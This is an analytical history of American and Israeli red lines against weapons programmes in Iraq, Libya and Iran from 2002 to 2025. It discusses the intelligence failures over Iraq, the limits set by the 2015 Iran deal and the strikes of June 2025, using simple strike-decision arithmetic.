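On 29 January 2002, four months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush announced a much wider doctrine than Begin's, which covered Israel's enemies. In his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress*, Bush (2002) named North Korea, Iran and Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" and promised that the United States would "not permit the world's most dangerous regimes to threaten us" with the most destructive weapons. Fourteen months later he sent an army into Iraq to enforce that promise, and the army found no such weapons.

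### A rule for a whole class of states

Bush signed a National Security Strategy on 17 September 2002 that turned the pledge into a general policy. In its introduction, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *A Distinctly American Internationalism* (2002), he said America would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The fifth chapter, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, applies this to "rogue states" seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It argues that such states are harder to deter than the Soviet Union was, and can hide their weapons and use them without warning. International lawyers had usually held that a state could strike first only against an imminent threat, such as an army massing on a border. The strategy proposes to "adapt" that requirement and act even when the time and place of the enemy's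 attack are uncertain. It calls this pre-emption, although it is describing preventive strikes.

The chapter also says that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction. In the strike inequality, a larger L (the loss if the project succeeds) lowers the q (the chance that the project is real) at which striking makes sense. If a government imagines terrorists with a nuclear bomb and triples L, the break-even q falls from 0.6 in the first example to 0.2, and the government will attack a project that it thinks probably doesn't exist.

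The strategy gave a targeted government little idea of how to comply. It defined rogue states partly by their weapons programmes, but also by their brutality at home, support for terrorism and hatred of the United States "and everything for which it stands". A government could give up its weapons programmes and still fit most of that description. The strategy also said that the United States would not use force in every case, and Bush used none against North Korea, whose nuclear programme was far more advanced than Iraq's.

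### How the tubes became a nuclear programme

In December 2000 American intelligence agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to revive its nuclear programme. Three months later they learned that Iraq was trying to buy strong aluminium-alloy tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to that use and more likely meant for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 about such rockets, which used tubes of exactly the same dimensions and material.

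A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, traced the dispute in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report. Everyone agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant them for one. When Iraq said they were for rockets, the CIA thought this was probably a cover story. The analysts were suspicious because in 1990 they had not expected an Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered how close Iraq had come. They were determined not to miss a hidden programme again, and some began to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment.

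In October 2002 US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The agencies put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes but admitted that they had little specific information about it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme, saying that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case".

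The Energy Department rejected the main evidence, the tubes, but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, which turned out to rest partly on forged documents. According to an analyst cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the department didn't want to contradict the nuclear finding just before a war. All but one of the agencies that took a position endorsed the conclusion, but they disagreed about the evidence for it.

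The evidence of biological weapons was worse. Nearly all the information about mobile germ-weapon factories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Some intelligence officials seriously doubted him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN in February 2003, but nobody told Powell.

Senior officials left most of the uncertainty out of their public statements. In September 2002, a month before the joint estimate, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told CNN that the tubes "really are only suited for nuclear weapons programs". The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) concluded that the administration had exaggerated the threat and that the agencies had given policymakers too stark a picture. The Silberman-Robb commission blamed poor analysis and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts.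 The Carnegie Endowment doubted this explanation because the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious and more accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. It also pointed out that the commission had not questioned the president or vice-president.

### What the inspectors reported

In November 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors returned after a four-year absence. Their two chiefs briefed the Council on 7 March 2003 (United Nations, 2003). Hans Blix, who was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had sent his teams on more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites. The teams arrived without notice and almost always got in promptly. They found some empty chemical munitions and a missile, the Al-Samoud 2, that could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq had begun to destroy these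 missiles under supervision.

Blix thought that Iraq's cooperation had improved since January but was not "immediate", as the resolution required, and that verifying its disarmament would take months. Iraq's declaration of weapons in December had contained no new evidence, and only 10 of the 38 people he had asked to interview in private had accepted his terms. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that after 218 inspections at 141 sites his agency had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme, and no sign that Iraq had tried to import the tubes for use in centrifuges.

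The more likely inspectors were to find a hidden programme, the more their reports of finding nothing should have changed minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 80 per cent sure a programme exists and thinks each round of inspections has an even chance of finding it. One round that finds nothing should lower its confidence to 67 per cent, and four independent rounds should lower it to 20 per cent. But if the government thinks Iraq hides things so well that each round has only a 5 per cent chance of success, the first clean round lowers its confidence only to 79 per cent, and reaching 20 per cent would take more than fifty rounds. This is roughly how ElBaradei's findings could reassure France and leave Washington unmoved.

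Powell told the Council that any progress so far was due to the large American force in the region. Blix also thought outside pressure had probably helped his inspectors get access. The threat of invasion was therefore helping inspectors gather information that could have made an invasion unnecessary. On 17 March Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the war began on the 20th.

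The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and published its conclusions in the Duelfer Report of September 2004. The report found that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991. The aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for rockets. Iraq had also secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and later abandoned the programme that made them. Saddam did hope to rebuild some of these capabilities, mainly to counter Iran, once the UN lifted the economic sanctions it had imposed in 1990, but he had no written plan.

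### Why Iraq could not prove its innocence

The War on the Rocks article *The Icarus Trap* explains that Saddam ordered the destruction of his weapons in the summer of 1991 without keeping records that could prove it. Inspectors then had to establish how much Iraq had once possessed and whether all of it was gone. Iraq also kept lying about its past programmes, usually admitting only what it thought the inspectors already knew. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted much more, including the extent of its biological weapons work. These disclosures were more truthful than any before them, but they convinced many inspectors and American officials that there must be more to find.

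Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders made the UN less likely to lift sanctions both when they revealed more about past cheating and when they continued to deny it. They also could not fully control their own officials. In a note for a Belfer Center seminar on this work, she observes that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. After years in which honesty could be dangerous, they may not have felt safe obeying that order.

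One reason the CIA mistakenly thought the tubes were for centrifuges was that Iraq had asked for much tighter manufacturing tolerances than a rocket seemed to need. The Iraq Survey Group found that engineers had tightened the specifications partly because their minister demanded quick results and because the lead production engineer was afraid of being blamed for rejected parts.

American policy gave Saddam little reason to risk full disclosure. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq complied on weapons. The following year the Iraq Liberation Act made removing Saddam official policy, as RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 1*, a scholarly discussion of the war, notes. In the target's inequality, the chance of being attacked despite complying (s_c) was therefore close to the chance of being attacked and stopped if it defied the line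 (s_d). Bush's final ultimatum raised s_c further because it told Saddam to leave the country, a demand that no disclosure about weapons could have met.

The American intelligence error and Iraq's failure to prove it had disarmed were separate problems. Better analysis would have made the October estimate less confident, but it would not have supplied Iraq's missing records. Even with the country under occupation, the Iraq Survey Group could not fully account for the biological weapons. Iraq had declared 157 germ bombs, and the group could confirm the destruction of at least 132, which left up to 25 whose remains it never found. A government trying to keep its secrets and its independence cannot be expected to prove more than investigators could under an occupation.

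South Africa was much more successful than Iraq at showing that it had disarmed. In 1993 its government disclosed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. It opened its production records to the IAEA, which found no sign that the account was incomplete. But South Africa wanted to be believed, and no foreign government was threatening to overthrow it.

### Were the weapons the reason for the war?

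Many scholars doubt that weapons were the main reason for the invasion. Joseph Stieb, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), divides the literature into two schools. The security school holds that Bush mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists. The hegemony school holds that he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, including by spreading liberal democracy. Ahsan Butt takes the hegemony view in a 2019 article, discussed in a review introduced by Rovner (2019). He argues that the September 11 attacks had challenged American authority, and that Washington wanted to show its strength by defeating a defiant ruler. On this view, no peaceful settlement would have achieved that aim, even if Iraq had disarmed completely.

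In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the main aim of the invasion was to stop a suspected nuclear programme before it shifted the balance of power in Iraq's favour. Their model, in which poor information leads a state to attack a programme that may not exist, fits the war well. It explains the timing less well, because Bush invaded in March 2003 while inspectors were supplying better information every week. One possible answer is that Bush expected Iraq to fool the inspectors, as it had before.

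If Butt is right, Iraq is a poor test of whether a red line can work, because compliance would not have saved Saddam. It is still good evidence about false alarms, because other countries' intelligence services, including those of governments that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons. Since 1991, a decade before Bush took office, Iraq had been failing to convince inspectors that it had disarmed.

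### Libya gives up its programme

Supporters of the war soon pointed to Libya as evidence of its benefits. On 19 December 2003, six days after American soldiers captured Saddam, Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. His envoys had approached British intelligence in March, just before the invasion. The timing suggests that fear played a part, but Libya had been trying to end its isolation for years. Martin Indyk, an American official who took part in secret talks with Libya in 1999, later wrote that it had offered to give up its weapons programmes then. Washington had given priority to a settlement over the 1988 bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, in Scotland. In October 2003 American and British officials also arranged for a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya to be stopped, which made it difficult for Libya to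 keep denying its nuclear programme.

*Who "Won" Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2005) attributes Libya's disarmament to a combination of pressure and diplomacy. It stresses that the United States and Britain asked Gaddafi to change his policies but did not demand his removal, so he had something to gain by complying. The invasion of Iraq may well have hastened the deal, but it probably wasn't enough to produce it. Libya also gave up less than it appeared to. It had bought a great deal of equipment, but much of it was still in boxes, and the country was far from making a bomb.

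Libya could show good faith in a way Iraq could not, because it had weapons equipment to hand over. Early in 2004, American aircraft carried centrifuge parts and bomb designs to the United States. But Gaddafi kept some chemical weapons, which became known only after his fall.

Gaddafi fell in 2011. His forces were advancing on rebels in Benghazi when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft bombed his army for seven months, and in October rebels captured and killed him. The intervention had nothing to do with his old weapons programmes, and nobody had promised in 2003 to protect him from an uprising. He had also enjoyed more than seven years of better relations with the West, and it is far from certain that he would have had a working bomb by 2011 if he had kept trying. But these distinctions matter less to another ruler deciding whether to disarm. The American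 and British governments had welcomed Gaddafi's disarmament and, under different leaders, later joined the attack on him.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry described the country's disarmament as a trick to leave it defenceless. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own. Both governments already had reasons to keep their programmes, so they may have used Libya more to justify that decision than to reach it.

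The argument still made later assurances harder to give. In the spring of 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya's disarmament in 2003 and 2004 as a model for North Korea. North Korean officials responded by recalling how Gaddafi had died. Trump tried to reassure Kim Jong Un that he would stay in power if he made a deal, but added that without one Kim would probably meet Gaddafi's fate.

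## American and Israeli declarations on Iran, 2003 to 2018

In August 2002, while the Bush administration was preparing for war with Iraq, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The heavy water was for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, a study for the CIA, notes that Iran at the time did not have to disclose a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived there. But in June 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material it already had. Over the next ten years, American and Israeli leaders repeatedly declared an Iranian bomb unacceptable, while Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to almost 20,000.

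### What Bush ruled out

On 18 June 2003, two months after American troops took Baghdad, a reporter asked President Bush how he would stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. He replied that the international community must make clear that "we will not tolerate the construction of a nuclear weapon", according to the White House's *President Discusses Medicare, Iraq, Iran and the Middle East* (2003). A senior official said Bush had planned the message in advance, RFE/RL reported, but he did not say what would happen if Iran ignored it.

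Bush's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, was no clearer the next day. He said that "we" meant the international community (The American Presidency Project, *Press Gaggle by Ari Fleischer*, 2003). Asked twice about military action, he would say only that Bush did not rule out options anywhere in the world. A week later Bush told reporters that if Iran did not keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, "we'll deal with that when they don't" (The Washington Times, 2003).

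Over the next four years, Bush broadened what he said Iran must not have. In August 2005 he told an Israeli interviewer that Iran must not have a programme "that could yield to a nuclear weapon". He said all options were on the table and force was the last of them, according to The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Israeli Television Channel 1 in Crawford, Texas* (2005). At a news conference excerpted in Iran Watch's *President George W. Bush Remarks on Iran at Press Conference (Excerpts)* (2007), he said anyone who wanted to avoid World War III ought to want to keep Iran from having the knowledge to make a nuclear weapon. His spokeswoman later called the World War III remark a rhetorical point.

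Bush at first forbade Iran a nuclear weapon, but he later forbade even the knowledge of how to make one. Bombing cannot remove knowledge, and Iran would have struggled to say what would satisfy him. The vague threat was still useful in diplomacy, because governments that opposed an attack could tolerate a threat that committed nobody to one. In a passage of his memoir quoted by Iran Times, Bush writes that he was trying to hold a coalition together to avoid a war.

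### The estimate of December 2007

In 2005 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. On 3 December 2007 the government published the main findings of a new estimate, which began with the judgement that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The agencies had high confidence in this and moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.

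A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as designing and building a weapon, along with any secret enrichment. This excluded the declared enrichment at Natanz, which was still going on. The agencies believed that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a bomb, and would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one between 2010 and 2015. As Treverton points out, the supply of this material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb, but that point was missing from the published findings.

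The day after the estimate's publication, Bush insisted that Iran was as dangerous as before (White House, *Press Conference by the President*, 2007). But in his memoir he complained that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Warmonger*, 2010). A speaker at an event transcribed by the Brookings Institution (2012) agreed that the threat of force was gone for the time being, but said a clash in the Persian Gulf could quickly revive it. Bush also found that European, Russian and Chinese interest in new sanctions had faded.

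The estimate weakened the case for a strike much more if the United States was forbidding a weapon than if it was forbidding the ability to enrich uranium. The agencies no longer believed Iran was building a weapon, so q in the strike inequality (the chance that the project is real) fell sharply for a ban on weapons. It stayed close to 1 for a ban on enrichment, since inspectors could watch the centrifuges running. Bush argued for the wider ban, saying that Iran could pass what it learned at Natanz to a hidden programme. A reporter pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit such knowledge. After Iraq, a war to stop Iran from learning something it might later misuse would have been very hard to justify.

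Threats may have brought about the 2003 halt. The agencies attributed it mainly to international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's secret work was exposed. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suspected that Iran was afraid because American armies had just occupied countries on both sides of it. Farideh Farhi, an Iran specialist at the University of Hawaii, told NPR Illinois (2007) that if the estimate was right about the date, fear of military action was probably the cause. In 2003, the UN had not yet imposed any sanctions.

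Other explanations fit the date equally well. The IAEA had given Iran until the end of October 2003 to correct its record, and more intrusive inspections would have made secret weapons work riskier. The invasion had also removed Saddam Hussein, whose pursuit of a bomb had given Iran a reason to want one. Even if Kissinger was right, Bush's words in June probably added little to the fear the invasion had caused.

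### Prevention instead of containment

Iran suspended enrichment in 2003 under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed it in January 2006. In September 2009 Western leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. The following year Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran.

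On 4 March 2012, in *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference*, President Obama (2012) told the main pro-Israel lobby in Washington that he did not have "a policy of containment" and that his policy was to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon. This ban was narrower than those Bush declared later in his presidency, because it covered the weapon but not the knowledge or the programme. Obama was also more specific about enforcement, listing political isolation, diplomacy and monitoring, "crippling sanctions", and military preparation for any contingency. By rejecting containment, he gave up the fallback Lyndon Johnson had used with China, which was to let the rival have the bomb and deter its use.

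Obama still did not say what Iran would have to do to provoke an attack. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks he had good reason to be vague. If the line is precise, the target knows how close it can safely go, and the country that drew the line may later have to act mainly to protect its credibility. Obama faced the second problem after he warned Syria's government in August 2012 against using chemical weapons.

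Obama also addressed the speech to Israel. Gearan (2012), in *Obama*, reported for the Associated Press that he was trying to head off an Israeli strike that could come that spring, which Washington considered premature. If Israel believed his promise, it had less reason to attack on its own. But Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, set a wider ban than Obama's at the same conference. In *PM Netanyahu at AIPAC Conf 2012* (Netanyahu, 2012), he said Israel would not let those who sought its destruction "possess the means to achieve that goal". Israel had no bombs that could reach Iran's deepest plants, so its chance to attack would end before that of the United States.

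### Netanyahu's line at the United Nations

On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu, in *The Red Line*, held up a cartoon of a bomb before the UN General Assembly. He divided the enrichment needed for a bomb into three stages and drew a red line with a marker pen at the end of the second. He said Iran had finished the first stage, low enrichment, which he put at 70 per cent of the way. It was well into the second, medium enrichment, and at its current rate would finish by the next spring or summer. It would then need only months or weeks to make enough highly enriched uranium for its first bomb.

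Netanyahu said he had chosen enrichment for his red line because it needed thousands of centrifuges in large plants that an attacker could see and hit, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a classroom-sized workshop that foreign spies might never find. He said Kennedy's red line over Cuba had prevented war, and predicted that Iran would back down if it faced a clear one. He never said who would attack if Iran did not back down. The Forward's *Netanyahu Calls for 'Clear Red Line' on Iran* described the speech as a retreat from the threat of an imminent Israeli strike, because it moved the danger to the following summer.

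He did not give a quantity either, but analysts could work one out. Singh (2012), in *Defining Our Red Lines*, took the line to mean enough uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent to make one weapon after further enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran*, that is roughly 240 to 250 kilograms. This is the weight of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. So 245 kilograms of gas contains about 165 kilograms of uranium, including some 33 kilograms of uranium-235. Further enrichment would lose some of the uranium-235 as waste and leave about 25 kilograms, the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb, in the weapons-grade product.

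### How Iran stayed below it

By August 2013 Iran had produced 372.5 kilograms of the 20 per cent gas, well over the amount Netanyahu's line implied. But it had converted or was converting half of this into uranium oxide, a powder used to make reactor fuel. Trend's *Iran's Uranium Stock Stagnates as Reactor Delayed, IAEA Says* (2013) put the remaining stock at 185.8 kilograms. Iran had made 48.5 kilograms in the previous three months, but its stock had grown by less than 4. Earlier reports had shown increases of about 32 and 15 kilograms, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

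Netanyahu's line plausibly explains this pattern because the stock grew more slowly as it approached the limit, even though production continued. Sanctions explain it less well. They gave Iran a reason to seek a settlement, but none depended on whether Iran held 180 or 260 kilograms of gas.

Iran had told the IAEA (2013) that it was enriching to 20 per cent to make fuel for research reactors, which requires turning the gas into oxide. It had also started converting uranium before Netanyahu spoke. Singh noticed that Iran had tended to push ahead during lulls in negotiations and then return to talks to reduce the pressure. The stock's growth slowed most sharply between May and August 2013, the period when Hassan Rouhani was elected. He had promised Iranians relief from sanctions and had good reason to avoid a crisis before talks began.

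Netanyahu's line probably affected how much gas Iran kept and how quickly it converted the rest, but there is little sign that it changed Iran's decision to enrich. The figures also cannot show how much Iran acted out of fear of Israel and how much to avoid giving Israel or the United States a pretext for attacking. Iran would have wanted to avoid a pretext to some extent even without the speech.

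Iran could also stay within the line without giving up much. It could turn the oxide back into gas fairly easily, and Singh warned that it might get around the limit by enriching small batches to higher levels or by building better centrifuges. The Washington Institute later concluded that Iran had so many centrifuges that its large stock of 3.5 per cent uranium had become crucial to any breakout calculation. A year after drawing the line, Netanyahu told the General Assembly that Iran was preparing to cross it quickly, according to a United Nations summary. Iran had stayed within the limit while the time it needed to make enough material for a bomb kept shrinking.

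### Sabotage, sanctions and preparations for war

While issuing these declarations, the United States and Israel were also acting against the programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected the control systems at Natanz and made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It destroyed perhaps a thousand centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. Journalists and researchers generally attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Unknown attackers, widely believed to be working for Israel, also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012.

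Sanctions did more lasting harm. The Security Council tightened them in 2010, and the United States then targeted Iran's central bank and oil sales. A European ban on Iranian oil took effect in July 2012. Netanyahu acknowledged in his UN speech that sanctions had badly hurt Iran's economy, but said they had not stopped the nuclear programme.

The military preparations were aimed mainly at Fordow. The United States developed a bomb weighing nearly 14 tonnes to reach buried targets, and only American heavy bombers could carry it. This gave Obama a credible threat of denial, at least for a while. But Lebovic notes that a strike might give Iran more reason to rebuild and want a weapon, and less reason to admit inspectors who could help with future targeting.

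### The agreements of 2013 and 2015

In November 2013 Iran reached an interim agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It stopped installing centrifuges, suspended work on the Arak reactor and accepted daily inspections at its enrichment plants. It also agreed to get rid of its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, the stock that Netanyahu's line had limited. In return it received modest sanctions relief and access to some frozen money.

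The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed on 14 July 2015. Iran would cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000. For ten years it would enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of them, all of an old design and located at Natanz. For fifteen years it would do no enrichment at Fordow, enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent elsewhere, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, down from about 10,000. Iran would also rebuild the Arak reactor to make less plutonium and give inspectors wider access. In return, the other governments would lift their nuclear-related sanctions.

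American officials said these limits would lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, and starting with 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent would save Iran about 900. Each of the old centrifuges does slightly less than one unit of work a year, so 5,000 of them would need about a year to do the remaining 4,500. Before the deal, Iran was running about twice as many centrifuges and had enough low-enriched uranium to skip most of the work.

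The limits on enrichment were temporary. Iran could begin introducing advanced centrifuges after eight and a half years, and most of the main restrictions would end after ten or fifteen.

### Did threats or concessions bring the deal?

One view is that Iran negotiated because it feared an attack. The 2007 estimate had concluded that its leaders weighed costs and benefits, so a credible threat should have influenced them. They had also been careful to stay below Netanyahu's line. Israel's threats may also have worked indirectly, by persuading European and Asian governments that tougher sanctions were the best way to avoid a war.

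The timing does not fit this view very well. American presidents had been saying since Bush's first term that all options were on the table, without getting a deal. In August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Obama prepared to strike Syria but then accepted a Russian plan for its government to surrender its chemical weapons. If fear of American bombs had been driving Iran, his decision not to strike should have made it bolder. Instead, Iran signed the interim agreement less than three months after that decision.

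The other view is that Iran agreed because Washington stopped demanding an end to enrichment. In 2007 Bush was still refusing to join talks unless Iran first suspended enrichment. Obama's officials held secret talks with Iran in Oman, and in early 2013, before Rouhani's election, they indicated that they might accept a limited enrichment programme. Under the target's inequality, this concession could matter even if the threat stayed the same. In the earlier example, the target put its chance of being attacked despite complying at 0.5, and it defied the red line because 12 was less than 15. If it can keep part of its programme, it gives up 35 by complying instead of 50. The comparison is then 12 against 10.5, so it complies.

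But permission to enrich can't explain why Iran gave up two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, since it was already enriching without permission. Iran needed relief from sanctions, which had tightened sharply in 2012. Most likely, sanctions made refusal economically damaging and the American concession on enrichment made agreement possible. The threat of force probably mattered less than either, and its clearest effect was on how Iran handled its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent.

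### The American withdrawal

The agreement was also a test of assurance. Iran was supposed to get lasting relief from sanctions in return for verifiable limits on its nuclear program. But the deal was not a treaty, and in March 2015 forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. Iran also still had to fear Israel, which was not a party to the deal. Even Obama had told Iran in his 2012 speech not to doubt Israel's right to decide for itself what its security required.

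President Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and began restoring sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. He objected that those limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. He also cited documents that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse and Netanyahu had presented a week earlier. The documents described Iran's past work on a nuclear weapon, most of it from before 2004. Two weeks later the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands for a new agreement, including that Iran end all enrichment and withdraw from Syria.

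Iran had complied, and the United States had restored the penalties and asked for more concessions. In one respect this damaged later assurances more than Gaddafi's fall did, because the United States abandoned the nuclear bargain itself. But the breach was less severe than in Libya, because Trump restored sanctions and did not attack. Iran had also known that a new president might leave the deal, and it had received more than two years of sanctions relief.

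When Trump announced the withdrawal, he repeated that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, but he did not say what step towards one would bring an attack. Brewer and Miller (2021) write in *A Redline for Iran?* that presidents since Bush had mostly been able to leave that question open because Iran was many months, if not years, away from having enough material for a bomb. By leaving the deal, Trump gave Iran a reason to abandon the limits that kept it that far away.

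## Iran from 2018 to 2026: near-weapons capability, strikes and war

For a year after President Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran kept to the agreement's limits and waited for European governments to make up for the trade it had lost. They could not, and in July 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits, first on the size of its uranium stock and then on the level of enrichment. By June 2025 it had enough uranium enriched close to weapons grade for about ten bombs, though it had not built one. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear plants that month and went to war with it the following February. Inspectors have not been able to check its highly enriched uranium since the June 2025 attacks began.

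### Enrichment to 60 per cent

Iran took its biggest steps after attacks on the programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's weapons work before 2003, and the Iranian parliament responded with a law ordering enrichment to 20 per cent. An explosion cut the power at Natanz on 11 April 2021, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent. That June a drone damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. Iran repaired the workshop but also moved some manufacturing to Isfahan, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso. Their *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* attributes the Karaj attack to Israel, and most observers attribute the other two attacks to Israel as well.

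Iran probably wanted leverage as well as revenge. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna a few days before the explosion at Natanz, and Iran could trade away a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

An enrichment plant that discards its waste at 20 per cent can make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium from roughly 49 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium. This takes only 63 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, compared with about 5,400 when starting from natural uranium. A thousand advanced centrifuges, each doing five units a year, could do this in under five days. American estimates of Iran's breakout time fell accordingly, from about a year under the agreement to 12 days in early 2023. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, estimated that it was probably less than a week.

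Iran was then adding about 40 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent each month, close to one bomb's worth. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began in June. That is enough for nine bombs at 49 kilograms each, or ten if the plant processing it wasted less. PISM's *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), an analysis from a Polish foreign-policy institute, estimates that Iran could have made eight or nine bomb cores within a few months. If Iran had used its full capabilities without interference, the material might have been enough for 20 to 22.

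By early 2022 Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 20 per cent had also passed the red line Netanyahu drew at the United Nations in 2012. Israel did not bomb the enrichment plants in response. Netanyahu was out of office by then, and the United States had a different red line.

### What the presidents ruled out

American presidents continued to forbid the finished weapon. In January 2020, after Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, Trump said Iran would never be allowed to have a nuclear weapon while he was president. President Biden told Israel's president in June 2021 that Iran would never get one "on my watch". A year later in Jerusalem, he signed a declaration that the United States was prepared to use all elements of its national power to prevent it. Iran could enrich uranium to 60 per cent and stockpile it for four years without violating any of these prohibitions.

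On 25 March 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that American intelligence agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. They also believed that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (Gabbard 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). She added that Iran's uranium stock was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. She also said that Iranians had begun to discuss a bomb in public, breaking a decades-long taboo, and that this had probably emboldened those in the government who wanted one.

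As with the 2007 estimate, q in the strike inequality was low if the line forbade a weapon, and almost 1 if it forbade the ability to make one quickly.

Trump, back in office, was meanwhile moving the American red line towards the capability to build a weapon. In March 2025 he wrote to Khamenei proposing talks and allowing about two months for a deal. At the end of the month he told an interviewer that there would be bombing without a deal. When talks opened in April, his envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent, the old limit. The next day Witkoff said that Iran must stop all enrichment, and by late May that was the settled American demand.

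This was compellence, and it demanded much more than Iran had accepted in 2015. When reporters asked Trump in June about the intelligence agencies' assessment, he said Gabbard was "wrong". The exchange came up again at a congressional hearing in 2026, as ABC News reported in *Gabbard doubles down on deferring to Trump*.

### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, for the first time since 2005. The case rested mainly on Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, much of it connected with work before 2004. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Iran replied by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing first, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian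 enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. Trump said he had given Iran 60 days and this was day 61. Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had begun taking steps to turn it into weapons, a conclusion American intelligence had not reached. Over the following days Israel struck Natanz and Isfahan and killed senior commanders and, by PISM's count, 14 nuclear scientists.

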